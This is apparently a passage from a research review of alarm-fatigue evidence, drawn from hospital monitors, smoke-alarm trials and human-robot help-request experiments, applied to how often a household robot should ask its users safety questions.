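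These times are hard to interpret as a measure of attention. Low-severity alarms fall silent by themselves if the patient's readings return to normal, but staff still have to confirm them, so a long delay may only mean that staff left a message on the screen after the problem had passed. A fast confirmation may not show attention either, since a nurse can press the button without looking at the patient. Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were true and did not measure how many each nurse heard.

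### Nurses on video

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours and timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a door or window, after a potentially critical alarm. They counted only alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, and compared the response times with the number of non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

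Response times rose with the number of earlier non-actionable alarms. In intensive care, the modelled time was 2.8 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms, 5.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On the general ward, the corresponding times were 7.7, 11.5 and 15.6 minutes.

The raw response times on the general ward show a less clear pattern. The median was 9.8 minutes in the group with the fewest earlier alarms and 8.3 minutes in the group with the most, so the typical response was no slower. But nurses answered three quarters of the alarms within 17.8 minutes in the first group, compared with 57.6 minutes in the second. If a robot's user behaved like this, many queries would get an answer at the usual speed, but about a quarter would wait roughly an hour or longer, probably long past any time-out.

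A nurse who doesn't respond to an alarm may have noticed it and decided it didn't need a response. *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study in which nine nurses on a children's ward chose not to respond to 67% of alarms. Their most common reason was that the circumstances were reassuring, for example because a medical team was already with the patient.

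### What nurses report

Most recent research on alarm fatigue relies on nurses' own reports. Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, surveyed 70 nurses at a Munich hospital, whose average alarm fatigue score was 49% of the maximum. They found no significant difference by working hours or experience, but only six nurses in the comparison by experience had worked for a year or less, so the study could easily have missed a difference there. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, reviewed 13 articles, which they included regardless of quality, and cite a figure of 93% for the share of nurses who said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

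Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 nurses in China for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care*. One said that a person's threshold for noticing alarms rises over time, like tolerance to a drug. The same nurse described a patient whose blood pressure suddenly fell while a colleague had her back turned. Someone had silenced the blood-pressure alarm, so staff noticed late. They resuscitated the patient, but the recovery was poor. In another case, a nurse who often wanted to mute the monitor had left it on, and it detected a sudden fall in blood pressure that might have killed the patient.

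That nurse told Zhu and colleagues that people should never turn alarms off, but also said that when a patient had been there for several days and the same alarm kept sounding, the thing to do was press the silence button without checking. Silencing one alarm is different from disabling it, so the two statements don't strictly conflict. Still, the nurse could have appeared either careful or careless on a questionnaire, depending on the question.

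Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 nurses and nurse managers in Beijing for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. One manager said she sometimes paid less attention to alarms because harm from them seemed rare. Another participant said that some people turn alarms off. A robot's user could come to think the same of its queries much sooner, since most households would go years without a serious accident.

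Self-reports are weaker evidence than logs or video because people cannot report an alarm they failed to notice. Those who volunteer may also differ from those who don't. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a Brazilian survey, only 92 of the 200 staff invited took part. The questionnaires also often measure something other than missed alarms. Hohenwallner and colleagues used one with questions about headaches, concentration, motivation and whether the ward updates its instructions, so someone could score highly and still respond to every alarm.

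*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) compared questionnaire answers with video recordings in a Dutch unit for newborn babies. Most of the 56 nurses who responded considered critical alarms clinically relevant. Yet video of ten babies showed that when nurses were outside the room, they came in within 90 seconds for only 26% of critical alarms. The nurses said that they first checked their handheld devices and considered what they knew about the baby. Many alarms also ended before anyone could arrive, since the typical low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds. The nurses may therefore have been right not to come in, even if the alarms were relevant.

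### The deaths behind the 2013 alert

In 2010 a patient at a US medical centre went into cardiac arrest after several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. According to Drew and colleagues, federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue, which they concluded had contributed to the patient's death.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued an alert about alarm safety in 2013. According to Zhu and colleagues, the commission counted 98 patients with alarm-related injuries from January 2009 to June 2012. Of these, 80 died, 13 permanently lost some function and five needed longer care. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites a separate US Food and Drug Administration count of 566 alarm-related deaths.

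Zhu and colleagues add that the real number of injuries may be up to ten times the published number. Hospitals report many such events voluntarily, and a death is harder to overlook than a delay that did no lasting harm, which probably helps explain why 82% of the Joint Commission's cases were fatal. The count also excludes ignored alarms that turned out not to matter and dangerous ones that nurses caught in time.

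Alarm fatigue also does not cause every alarm-related death. Bråberg and colleagues describe a patient who died of breathing problems after staff turned off the alarms following an operation and did not turn them back on. The staff might have been tired of false alarms, or they might have forgotten to turn the alarms back on. Even in the 2010 case, the nurses' being out of earshot might explain why they did not recall the alarms.

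These cases are good evidence that people die when staff miss or disable alarms. To calculate the answer reliability r, we would also need to know how many dangerous alarms staff acted on. Paine and colleagues note that the case for making alarms a national priority in the US rested largely on anecdotes, databases of reported events and small studies.

### Does the number of alarms slow people down?

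Wards with many alarms are often busy and have very sick patients, and most of their alarms need no action. Any of these facts could slow nurses down even if the number of alarms itself had no effect. Bonafide and colleagues could not separate these explanations in their first video study because they had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or illness.

They then ran a larger study that could. It took place at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, which describes 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 patients on one unit. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, or one in 235, and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. This time, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect how quickly nurses responded, though several other factors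 did.

| Faster responses | Minutes | Slower responses | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Other alarms | 10.4 |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 | Nurse caring for more than two patients | 10.6 |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse with a year or more | 8.8 |
| Patient under the complex-care service | 5.3 | Other patients | 11.1 |
| Patient with earlier alarms that needed intervention | 5.5 | Patient without them | 10.7 |
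| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family in the room | 11.7 |

Bonafide and colleagues suggest that nurses judge quickly and intuitively how likely an alarm is to mean a life-threatening condition. Most of the table fits this account. A lethal-rhythm alarm, a complex patient or an earlier emergency gives a nurse reason to worry, while a nurse might expect a parent at the bedside to call for help. Staffing is different because nurses with several patients may believe that an alarm is serious and still be unable to leave the patient they are with.

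The judgment could also explain the earlier result without any fatigue. Some patients set off alarms all day because of a poor signal or a long-standing condition, and nurses who learn that those alarms rarely matter may sensibly respond to them more slowly. Joshi and colleagues similarly found that nurses responded more slowly to babies with chronic illnesses and faster to unstable ones.

A study of adult surgical patients by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues points more towards workload than distrust. As Paine and colleagues summarise it, nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. The number of false alarms made no difference. If distrust were the main cause, false alarms should have slowed nurses more than true ones, even though true alarms also create work. Johansson and colleagues' emergency-department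 figures could reflect either cause, because the hours with the most alarms were probably also busy hours for patients. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* reports that a reminder to nurses was associated with response times 15% to 23% shorter, so prompting may matter as well as the number of alarms.

These results don't rule out that nurses slow down over several years as they learn that almost no alarm matters. Thirty more alarms in an afternoon would then make little difference, so a study that compares two-hour periods could find no effect of volume even if useless alarms had slowed everyone. The faster responses of nurses in their first year fit this explanation, but experienced nurses may also be slower because they are better at knowing which alarms can wait. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know how often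 each group was late for an alarm that mattered, and 50 actionable alarms are very few for that purpose.

On balance, the hospital evidence suggests that a nurse's response to an alarm depends more on what the nurse believes about that alarm and whether they are free to respond than on how many alarms sounded recently. A question budget that drops a robot's queries at random would probably not lead people to take the remaining questions more seriously or make them freer to answer.

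### From the ward to the home

The robot in the household example asks about ten questions a day, while the Swedish nurses heard at least that many alarms in an hour. If the number of interruptions wears people down, a household should cope much better than a ward. But useful signals are also much rarer at home. On the children's ward, an actionable alarm came about once in every 11 hours of watching one patient, while the household gets a useful query about once every eight weeks. The ward nurses responded about twice as fast to patients who had already had a genuine alarm, and a householder would almost never have had a useful query recently.

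Nurses have training, a duty to respond and managers who may notice if they don't, all of which a householder lacks. Some nurses told Zhu and colleagues that their team leader required them to check every alarm, and that coworkers came to look if a piercing one went unanswered. But having other people around does not always help. A doctor interviewed by Johansson and colleagues said that staff may leave an alarm alone because they think it is somebody else's problem. Two residents who both receive a robot's query on their phones might easily do the same.

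The most reassuring hospital results are the fast responses to severe alarms, which took 11 seconds in Sweden and 1.2 minutes for lethal rhythms in Philadelphia. Those responses depend on a choice the monitor's designers made in advance, when they decided which conditions are deadly and gave them a distinct signal. A robot's designers can do the same for a hot stove, but a question about a hazard they didn't list, such as the snagged cord, would probably resemble a low-severity alarm. Staff confirm those alarms slowly, and when alarms become frequent, responses to them worsen more than responses to severe alarms do.

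A hospital monitor reports a condition, whereas a household robot asks for a decision. If a nurse ignores an alarm, the patient may continue to deteriorate, but when a robot waits for an answer, the greater danger is that someone approves its request carelessly. The nearest hospital equivalent is a nurse pressing the confirm button without looking at the patient, which an alarm log records as a quick response. Hospital studies mostly measure delay, which is tolerable when a robot can wait, and contain much less evidence about reflexive approval.

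## Smoke alarms and other household alarms that people disconnect

Householders can easily take the battery out of a smoke alarm and, unlike hospital staff, they have no colleagues to ask why it is silent. Researchers can return months later and test whether it still works. Smoke alarms therefore offer the closest record of what ordinary householders do with a safety device whose alarms are usually false.

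Interviewers for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024) visited 1,060 homes. In the previous year, 42% of households with smoke alarms had heard one go off when there was no fire, and 77% of those blamed cooking. Only 39 households, about 3%, had an accidental fire, and a smoke alarm alerted 21 of them. So more than 20 households had a false alarm for each one alerted to a fire. At that rate, a smoke alarm would alert a household to a fire about once every 50 or 60 years.

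The robot in the household example asks ten needless questions a day and one useful question every eight weeks. By comparison, more than half of homes go a year without a false smoke alarm. If people still disconnect their smoke alarms, a few false alarms must sometimes be enough to make them do it. But a false smoke alarm is far more unpleasant than a message on a phone, so the counts aren't directly comparable.

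### Comparing two kinds of smoke alarm

Most home smoke alarms use one of two sensors. An *ionization* alarm runs a small electric current between two electrodes and sounds when particles disrupt it. A *photoelectric* alarm shines a beam of light past a sensor and sounds when particles scatter light into it. According to the University of Washington's *Not all smoke alarms created equal* (2008), ionization alarms respond to flames, while photoelectric alarms are more sensitive to slow, smouldering fires. Cooking gives off small particles like those from flames, so it is more likely to set off an ionization alarm.

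*Ionization and photoelectric smoke alarms in rural Alaskan homes* (Fazzini, Perkins and Grossman, 2000) compared the two types of alarm in four Inupiat villages north of the Arctic Circle. In two villages, 65 homes got ionization alarms, and in the other two, 58 homes got photoelectric ones. Six months later, the researchers surveyed the 104 households they could contact. Homes with ionization alarms had false alarms at more than eight times the rate of homes with photoelectric ones. People had disconnected 11 of the ionization alarms (19%) and two of the photoelectric ones (4%).

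The villages were similar in population, income and house size. But every home in a village got the same kind of alarm, so a local event, such as a fire that frightened everyone, could have affected the result.

Mueller, Sidman and colleagues (2008), in *Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning alarms to individual households. They enrolled 761 low- and middle-income households in King County, Washington. After nine months, 20% of the ionization alarms and 5% of the photoelectric alarms did not work, most often because the battery was disconnected or missing. After 15 months, the ionization alarms were 2.7 times as likely to be not working or gone (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 4.1).

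A survey could find that homes with more false alarms have more disconnected alarms without showing that false alarms lead people to disconnect them. Those homes might be smaller, with the stove closer to the alarm, or their residents might be too busy to replace a battery. People who had disconnected an alarm might also remember it as worse than it was. In a randomized trial, researchers assign the sensors at random, so small homes and busy residents are spread roughly equally across both groups. A difference as large as 20% versus 5% is then almost certainly due to the sensor.

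Mueller and colleagues randomized the sensors, not the false alarms, so their trial leaves open how the sensor made the difference. Yang, Jones and colleagues examined this question in *Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?*, a randomized trial in rural Iowa. They followed the alarm nearest the kitchen in 628 homes for 42 months. In the final year, 25.6% of households with an ionization alarm there reported at least one false alarm from it, compared with 13.3% of those with a photoelectric alarm. By the end, 20.0% of the ionization alarms and 13.6% of the photoelectric alarms did not work.

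Alarms that had reportedly gone off falsely had about half the odds of still working as those that had not. An alarm that would otherwise have an 85% chance of working would have about a 74% chance. When Yang and colleagues took false alarms into account, the estimated effect of the sensor shrank by more than 15% and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that false alarms explain part of the difference, but it doesn't show how much. The measure was crude, since a resident who took down a troublesome alarm in the second year would have reported no false alarms in the fourth.

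The same trial's results were less clear after one year. Yang, Peek-Asa and colleagues (2008), in *Smoke Alarms by Type and Battery Life in Rural Households*, tested all 1,991 alarms in 643 homes and found no significant difference between ionization and photoelectric alarms in how many worked. But ionization alarms made up 70% of those with a missing battery and 82% of those with a disconnected one. These percentages imply that about 46 of the 973 ionization alarms (5%) had a missing or disconnected battery, compared with 17 of the 1,018 photoelectric ones (2%). Other faults and missing alarms were slightly more common among the photoelectric alarms, which narrowed the overall gap.

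| Study | Time since installation | Outcome | Ionization | Photoelectric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fazzini and colleagues, Alaska | 6 months | Disconnected | 19% | 4% |
| Mueller and colleagues, King County | 9 months | Not working | 20% | 5% |
| Yang and colleagues, Iowa, all alarms | 12 months | Not working | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, Iowa, nearest the kitchen | 42 months | Not working | 20.0% | 13.6% |

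In an earlier randomized trial in inner-city London, by contrast, only half the alarms were working after 15 months, and ionization alarms with long-life lithium batteries were the most likely to be working, according to Yang and colleagues' summary. In Iowa, lithium batteries had raised the share of working alarms near the kitchen by 7.9 percentage points after 42 months, slightly more than the 6.4 points gained from photoelectric sensors. False alarms are therefore one of several reasons smoke alarms stop working, and a count of non-working alarms overstates how many people switched one off in annoyance.

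### When a fire starts

*Fall back, spring into fire safety*, a notice from a fire service in Chatham County, Georgia, gives US figures for 2018 to 2022. Smoke alarms were present in 74% of reported home fires. Of home fire deaths, 43% resulted from fires in homes with no alarm and 16% from fires in homes where an alarm was present but failed to operate.

In an earlier analysis of more than 1.7 million fires between 2012 and 2016, 43% of the cases with malfunctioning alarms involved missing or disconnected batteries, according to Safety+Health's *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing, malfunctioning smoke alarms*. If that share also held for the later deaths, a missing or disconnected battery would have played a part in about 7% of all home fire deaths. A 2015 fact sheet from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a non-profit that develops fire codes, gave a similar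 share, 46%. The NFPA also named nuisance alarms as the leading reason people disconnect smoke alarms.

Deaths among people who ignore a working alarm seem to be less common. In Chatham County's figures, 9% of those who died in homes with working alarms had been alerted but failed to respond, or about 4% of all home fire deaths. Some of them were probably unable to get out, since Safety+Health reports that victims in homes with working alarms were more likely to have a disability or to be at least 75. These figures don't show how often people ignore an alarm and survive, but they suggest that a resident who has learned to distrust an alarm may still act on it when it sounds, which they can't do if it has been disconnected.

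### What makes people disconnect an alarm

Most people who disconnect a smoke alarm still think smoke alarms are useful. In CPSC's survey, 90% of households called them "extremely necessary", but an estimated 16% had no working smoke or carbon monoxide alarm. Among the 85 households that thought some of their smoke alarms might not work, 27% said they had deliberately disabled one. Of the nine households that had removed batteries, six said the batteries no longer worked and four said the alarm kept beeping or chirping.

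False alarms are most common close to the stove. During the first year in Iowa, 28% of the ionization alarms nearest the kitchen gave at least one false alarm, compared with 12% of all the ionization alarms in the trial. CPSC's interviewers found that 53% of the smoke alarms nearest the stove were within ten feet of it, closer than recommended. Moving such an alarm could prevent many false alarms without changing the sensor. If a robot's needless questions were similarly concentrated in one job, the person nearby could lose patience even if the average for the whole house looked tolerable.

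Removing the battery stops the noise immediately, but it disables the alarm until someone puts a battery back. One household told CPSC's interviewers that it had meant to replace the batteries and forgot. Alarms wired into the mains are harder to disable on impulse. NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* reports that hardwired alarms operated in 94% of fires large enough to trigger them, compared with 81% for battery-powered alarms. Some of that gap comes from batteries that ran down, and homes with hardwired alarms may differ in other ways.

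None of these trials compared alarms with and without a temporary silence button, so the button's benefit is a reasonable guess. A robot with a "pause questions for an hour" setting would start asking again automatically. With a "never ask again" setting, as with an alarm's missing battery, someone would have to remember to undo the change. Software users already have similar ways to switch off permission prompts.

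When one person disconnects an alarm, everyone who sleeps in the house loses some protection. Having more than one alarm limits this loss. The Iowa homes had about three each, and after a year 18.5% had at least one that did not work, but only 1.2% had no working alarm. Newer alarms are often interconnected, so they all sound when one detects smoke. Yang and colleagues warn that a nuisance alarm could then sound throughout the house and lead people to disable more of the system.

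A home may have several smoke alarms, but it has no backup for a robot's questions once someone switches them off. The resident the robot keeps interrupting will probably be the one who does so, while a toddler or a guest may bear much of the risk. The other adults might not notice that the questions have stopped, just as some households don't notice that an alarm has failed. Among households that told CPSC all their alarms worked, 16% had at least one that failed its first test.

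Carbon monoxide alarms are a closer match for hazards that a user cannot easily recognise, because people cannot see or smell the gas. In CPSC's survey, about 7% of households with such an alarm said it had gone off in the past year other than during a test. Of these, eight said they removed the battery, five unplugged or disconnected the alarm, ten opened the house to fresh air, six called the fire department and three left the house. These numbers are tiny, 41 households could not remember what they had done, and the survey did not separate real leaks from false alarms. Still, it is worrying that more households reported disabling the alarm than leaving or calling for help.

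### What fewer false alarms could buy

Photoelectric alarms sound less often and also detect some fires faster. *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements*, about a project in Cape Town, describes fire tests in full-size shacks, where photoelectric alarms reacted fastest to smouldering fires and only slightly more slowly than ionization alarms to flaming ones. The trials therefore mostly show what happens when a better-suited sensor reduces false alarms with little loss in detection. A question budget, by contrast, might reduce the number of questions a robot asks without making it any better at recognising danger.

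The King County results can give a rough idea of how much that matters. Suppose 20% of households switch off a robot that asks ten needless questions a day, 5% switch off one that asks a single needless question a day, and the rest answer every question correctly. The first robot asks a question for 90% of hazards, so its questions would prevent 0.9 × 0.80, or 72%, of accidents. Raising its threshold to cut false alarms tenfold would lower its sensitivity to 64%, and its questions would prevent 0.64 × 0.95, or 61%. If better perception made the same cut without lowering sensitivity, the figure would be 86%.

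On these assumptions, the higher threshold would help only if more than about a third of households would otherwise switch the questions off. That is possible, given that half the London alarms had stopped working within 15 months, though not all of them had been disabled on purpose. The calculation leaves out people who keep the questions on but answer carelessly. If fewer questions made them more careful, the case for asking less would be stronger.

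Smoke alarms are a poor guide to a robot's questions about unlisted hazards. An alarm covers one hazard that everybody understands, and the cause of a false alarm is often a smoking pan that the cook can see. A robot's question may concern something the user has never thought of as dangerous, so the user could find it harder to check the question and to see its value.

Smoke alarms, like hospital monitors, don't ask the user to approve anything. When a robot asks a question, saying yes is the easiest way to end the interruption, because one tap dismisses the question and lets the robot finish the task. Robot users may therefore have less reason to turn off its questions than cooks have to disconnect a smoke alarm, and more reason to approve without looking. A household could leave the questions on for years, approve every one unread, and still count as fully protected by the standard of a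 smoke-alarm trial.

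## Experiments with robots that ask people for help

In experiments where robots ask people questions, researchers can count how often people reply or refuse and ask how they feel about it. But most of these robots ask for information or a favour rather than for permission to do something that could turn out to be dangerous.

### A question at every turn

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to recognise simple pictures made from two paper shapes. A "house", for instance, was any pink triangle above any square. The teacher laid out two shapes, told Simon whether they made a house, and repeated this until satisfied with what Simon had learned. Simon could query the teacher by asking them to swap one of the shapes and label the new pair. The teachers knew they were free to ignore these queries.

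Each person taught Simon in four modes. In the first, it never asked questions. In the second, it asked after every labelled example. In the third, it asked only after an example from which it learned nothing, or once it could learn nothing more from over 80% of the possible pairs. In the fourth, it asked only when the teacher invited questions.

Teachers preferred the modes with questions to the silent one, and Simon learned more accurately when it asked questions. People found it hard to keep track of which pairs they had covered, and when Simon was silent, only six of the 24 taught the idea exactly. But when it asked at every turn, they felt significantly less in control than in any other mode, with an average rating of 4.46 on a scale from 1 (teacher in complete control) to 7 (Simon in complete control). Some felt bombarded by questions or peripheral to the lesson. One teacher found this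 mode "really easy because I didn't have to think", which is harmless in a lesson about paper shapes but would be a bad sign in someone approving a robot's plans.

Teachers answered a larger share of Simon's queries when it asked constantly than in either of the sparser modes, the opposite of what Cakmak and colleagues had expected. One likely reason is that a larger share of the queries in the sparser modes were useless. Simon could ask for only one shape to change at a time, so it sometimes needed two queries to reach a helpful pair, and it learned nothing new from the first. Teachers often recognised these useless queries, either by keeping track of what Simon had learned or by testing it on the pair it had requested, and then declined to answer. Teachers who had run the early part of the lesson themselves may also have been reluctant to give up control later, when a query might not fit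 their plan.

The result changed when Cakmak and colleagues looked only at useful queries. Teachers declined a higher share of these when Simon asked constantly, while most of the queries they declined in the third mode were empty. The comparison is imperfect because each mode was always paired with its own picture to teach, and people found some pictures easier than others. Still, it suggests that a company tracking only the overall answer rate could choose a mode in which people decline a larger share of the useful questions.

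Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019), in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, studied the order in which a robot asks questions. A learning robot commonly asks next about whatever it is least certain of, which they argue can slow the teacher down or lead to more mistakes. They compared this strategy with one that ordered questions to reduce the teacher's workload, and with a hybrid of the two. After 26 people had worked with a small humanoid robot, Racca and colleagues judged the hybrid a good compromise between how much the robot learned and how hard people had to work. Two robots that each ask ten questions a day could therefore demand very different amounts of effort. However, a robot that asks about hazards has less freedom to reorder its questions, because it has to ask about a lamp, for example, before moving it.

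### Asking people who are busy

In the teaching experiment, the teacher's only job was to answer Simon, but a household robot will often interrupt someone who is doing something else. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) varied how busy people were and how often a robot asked them for help. They recruited 140 people online to play an office worker who walked from room to room servicing computers, usually under time pressure. A mail robot repeatedly crossed the player's path and sometimes asked the player to lead it to a room. The share of meetings with a request was 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, depending on the player's group.

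The robot made 1,260 requests. Players led it to the right room after 29.3% of them, clicked "Can't Help" for 21.3% and ignored 45.3%. For the remaining 4.1%, they tried to help but got it wrong, or said yes and immediately abandoned the robot.

Busy players helped much less. The frequency of asking had no significant effect by itself, and players with free time were about as willing to help a robot that asked constantly as one that rarely asked. But frequent asking reduced help among busy players, and the busier they were, the more it did so. Nanavati and colleagues described this with a logistic model, which turns a score f into a probability between 0 and 1:

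$$P(\text{help}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}, \qquad f = h + c_1 + c_2\,b + c_3\,b\,\rho$$

Here h is the person's helpfulness, which is 0 for an average person. Busyness, b, is the shortest time the player needs to reach the next job, divided by the time available. The robot's frequency of asking, ρ, is the share of its last five meetings with that person in which it asked for help. The fitted constants are c₁ = −0.05, c₂ = −5.90 and c₃ = −8.60. Because ρ appears only multiplied by b, frequent asking has no effect on someone with unlimited time and matters more as time runs short.

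The table applies these constants to a person of average helpfulness. The last two columns show how many times the robot would get help in 100 meetings, calculated as the chance of help multiplied by the number of requests.

| How busy the person is | Chance of help if asked at 1 in 5 meetings | Chance of help if asked at every meeting | Times helped in 100 meetings, asking at 1 in 5 | Times helped in 100 meetings, asking at all |
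|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free time (b = 0) | 49% | 49% | 10 | 49 |
| Just enough time to help as well (b = 1/7) | 24% | 11% | 5 | 11 |
| Barely enough time for their own job (b = 1/3) | 7% | 0.8% | 1.4 | 0.8 |

For a moderately busy person, asking a fifth as often more than doubles the chance that any one request succeeds, but the robot gets less than half as much help in total. Asking less produces more help overall only for the busiest people. If answers to safety questions followed the same pattern, a question budget that dropped queries at random would prevent more accidents only in homes where the user was nearly always rushed. That result depends on the shape of the fitted curve. In the raw data, help did not fall steadily as the robot asked more often, and Nanavati and colleagues left finding the curve's true shape to later work.

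Whether people helped depended more on the person than on how often the robot asked. At the middle level of busyness, with the robot asking at every meeting, the model's estimated chance of help was 58% for a person one standard deviation more helpful than average and 1% for a person one standard deviation less helpful. Some players thought the robot should have known the building already, or that helping was someone else's job. Others felt sorry for it. Several said they helped on the condition that the robot improved, which it never did. An owner might also reasonably lose patience after explaining the same harmless cord five times.

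Nanavati and colleagues then used the model to decide when the robot should ask. Their planner started with an average estimate of a player's helpfulness and revised it after each response. The robot earned one point for reaching the right room and lost 0.2 points per request, a penalty that served as a question budget. In a second study, 100 people played two rounds each, one with this planner and one with a simpler planner that ignored either the differences between people or the person's situation.

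Over 20 meetings, the full planner asked for help 7.76 times on average and received it 3.83 times. The planner that ignored individual differences asked 9.64 times and received help 3.26 times, and the one that ignored the person's situation asked 10.40 times and received help 3.48 times. Nanavati and colleagues describe the full planner as asking 1.2 times less while still receiving more help, but the gain in help was statistically significant only against the planner that ignored the situation. Players also turned down far fewer requests from the full planner than from the other two.

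This is good evidence that a robot can ask less without losing help if it can choose when to ask. The mail robot could choose because it needed directions equally at every meeting, but a household robot may notice a danger while the user is busy. If it followed the same rule without giving extra weight to possible harm, it would tend to stay quiet about the lamp while the user was cooking, and it would learn to stop asking a resident who had ignored it several times. It would also direct its questions to whoever usually answered. Nanavati and colleagues warn that this could put more of the burden on women, who tend to be more helpful or are more strongly expected to be.

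### People who like being asked

Although some people complain about robots that ask too much, Simon's teachers preferred questions to silence. *Active Learning Improves the Teacher's Experience* (Reynaud, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos, 2022) bases the conclusion in its title on a case study of language grounding, in which a machine learns to connect words with the things they refer to.

The participants in *EgoAsk* also mostly liked questions. Eighteen people wearing smart glasses put away three boxes of household objects in a simulated home. In one round they decided what to tell the robot, in another it asked about the objects as they handled them, and in a third it asked afterwards. Eleven people ranked questions during the task first, five preferred questions afterwards, and two preferred no questions. Questions during the task received a higher interruption rating, but this is only tentative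 evidence that they interrupt more, because ratings did not differ significantly across the three conditions taken together. When the robot asked afterwards, people felt more need to think back to what they had been doing (a mean rating of 5.33 out of 7, compared with 3.56 when it asked during the task).

Participants understandably liked the questions, which relieved them of working out what the robot still needed to learn. But one participant couldn't tell whether the things the robot hadn't asked about were unimportant or whether it had missed them, or who was responsible for them. This hardly matters for mugs and notebooks, but the robot in the household example fails to ask about one in ten hazards, and a resident who assumes that it will raise anything important has stopped looking for those. The relief that participants welcomed could therefore lead residents to rely more on the robot's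 silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

People can also find a robot intrusive and still choose it. In *When Should Robots Intervene?* by Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026), 32 volunteers picked food, drinks and pills for a fictional patient in a simulated hospital storeroom while a robot advised them. One version of the robot followed them closely, offered help when they turned or moved, and asked them to face it during conversations. The other kept its distance and spoke up mainly when someone turned towards it or reached a place where they might need help. Participants rated the first version as more intrusive (2.88 out of 5, compared with 1.91), but 14 preferred it, 15 preferred the second and three had no preference. Those who chose the first version said it gave them more of a sense of company in an unfamiliar place.

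The two versions spoke almost equally often, averaging 28.1 and 25.8 utterances per session, so the difference in intrusiveness probably had more to do with the robot's closeness and its demands for attention than with how much it said. A limit on the number of questions would do little to reduce that kind of annoyance. This robot was offering help, and people may be less patient with one that needs help from them.

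These preferences suggest that people are unlikely to resent every robot that asks questions, but they are weaker evidence about a robot whose questions rarely matter. In the teaching experiments, the robot could usually use the answer, and people could see it learn. A user who confirms that a cord is loose gains almost nothing unless the robot remembers the answer and asks less often about similar cords.

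### When the robot comes back

People who like a robot in its first hour may not go on liking it. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior*, Xu, van der Horst and colleagues (2025) used a small robot that played a guessing game with people and then urged them to stand up and walk around during a five-minute break. Sixty-six people returned a week later, played the game again and heard a similar request. Among these 66, the number who stayed seated for the whole break rose from five to 18, and the average time spent on their feet fell by about a minute.

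The robot's request was about exercise, so it was neither a query nor a false alarm. Xu and colleagues suggest that the novelty had worn off, that people had realised the robot did not react to what they did, or that they felt less obliged to be polite to a familiar robot. Any of these could also affect how people answer questions, so trials with a new robot may overstate how well its owner will respond a month later. Someone who feels obliged to be polite may also say yes to a plan they have doubts about.

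In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university corridor for about three weeks. The robot didn't ask for help, but it made mistakes, some of them programmed by the researchers, such as forgetting the coffee capsule. The 49 customers visibly reacted to 42 of the 43 errors and physically helped the robot in 44% of cases. People watching a robot can evidently catch problems that it never asks about. However, these customers took an average of 19 seconds to react, which would be too slow to stop a pitcher from falling off the edge of a table.

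Seven customers came back for more coffee, and three of them paid less attention on later visits, walking away or looking at their phones while the robot worked. Seven people are far too few to estimate how quickly attention fades, but the behaviour is unsurprising, since people have a machine make their coffee so that they can do something else.

People's reactions to errors can weaken within a single session. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025) asked 42 people to direct a "trainee robot", played by an actor in mirrored sunglasses, in sorting twelve items of laundry into the right baskets. For 26 of the participants, the actor deliberately mishandled six of the items. One participant laughed, leaned forward and smiled at the first error, but by the fourth only smiled and said "ok".

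A calmer reaction isn't necessarily worse, and some participants stopped the actor before an item reached the wrong basket. Others apologised or doubted their own instructions, although they had done nothing wrong. A householder prone to the same self-doubt might feel uneasy about the lamp but assume the robot knows better and let it carry on.

### Robots that ask twice, or not at all

A robot can also over-ask by repeating itself. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five AI models, all now well out of date, could plan a simulated robot's actions around hazards. In one task, the robot had to cut fruit while a person's hand was near the knife. It could call for human help, which the simulation provided automatically.

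OpenAI's GPT-4o called for help in 88 of 100 runs of this task. It made 168 calls in all, and 80 of them were repeats within the same run. The repeats came from 28 runs. In 20 of those, the robot had also failed to plan a movement, so it may have called again because it was stuck. In one run of another task, putting down a knife, it called seven times and still didn't finish.

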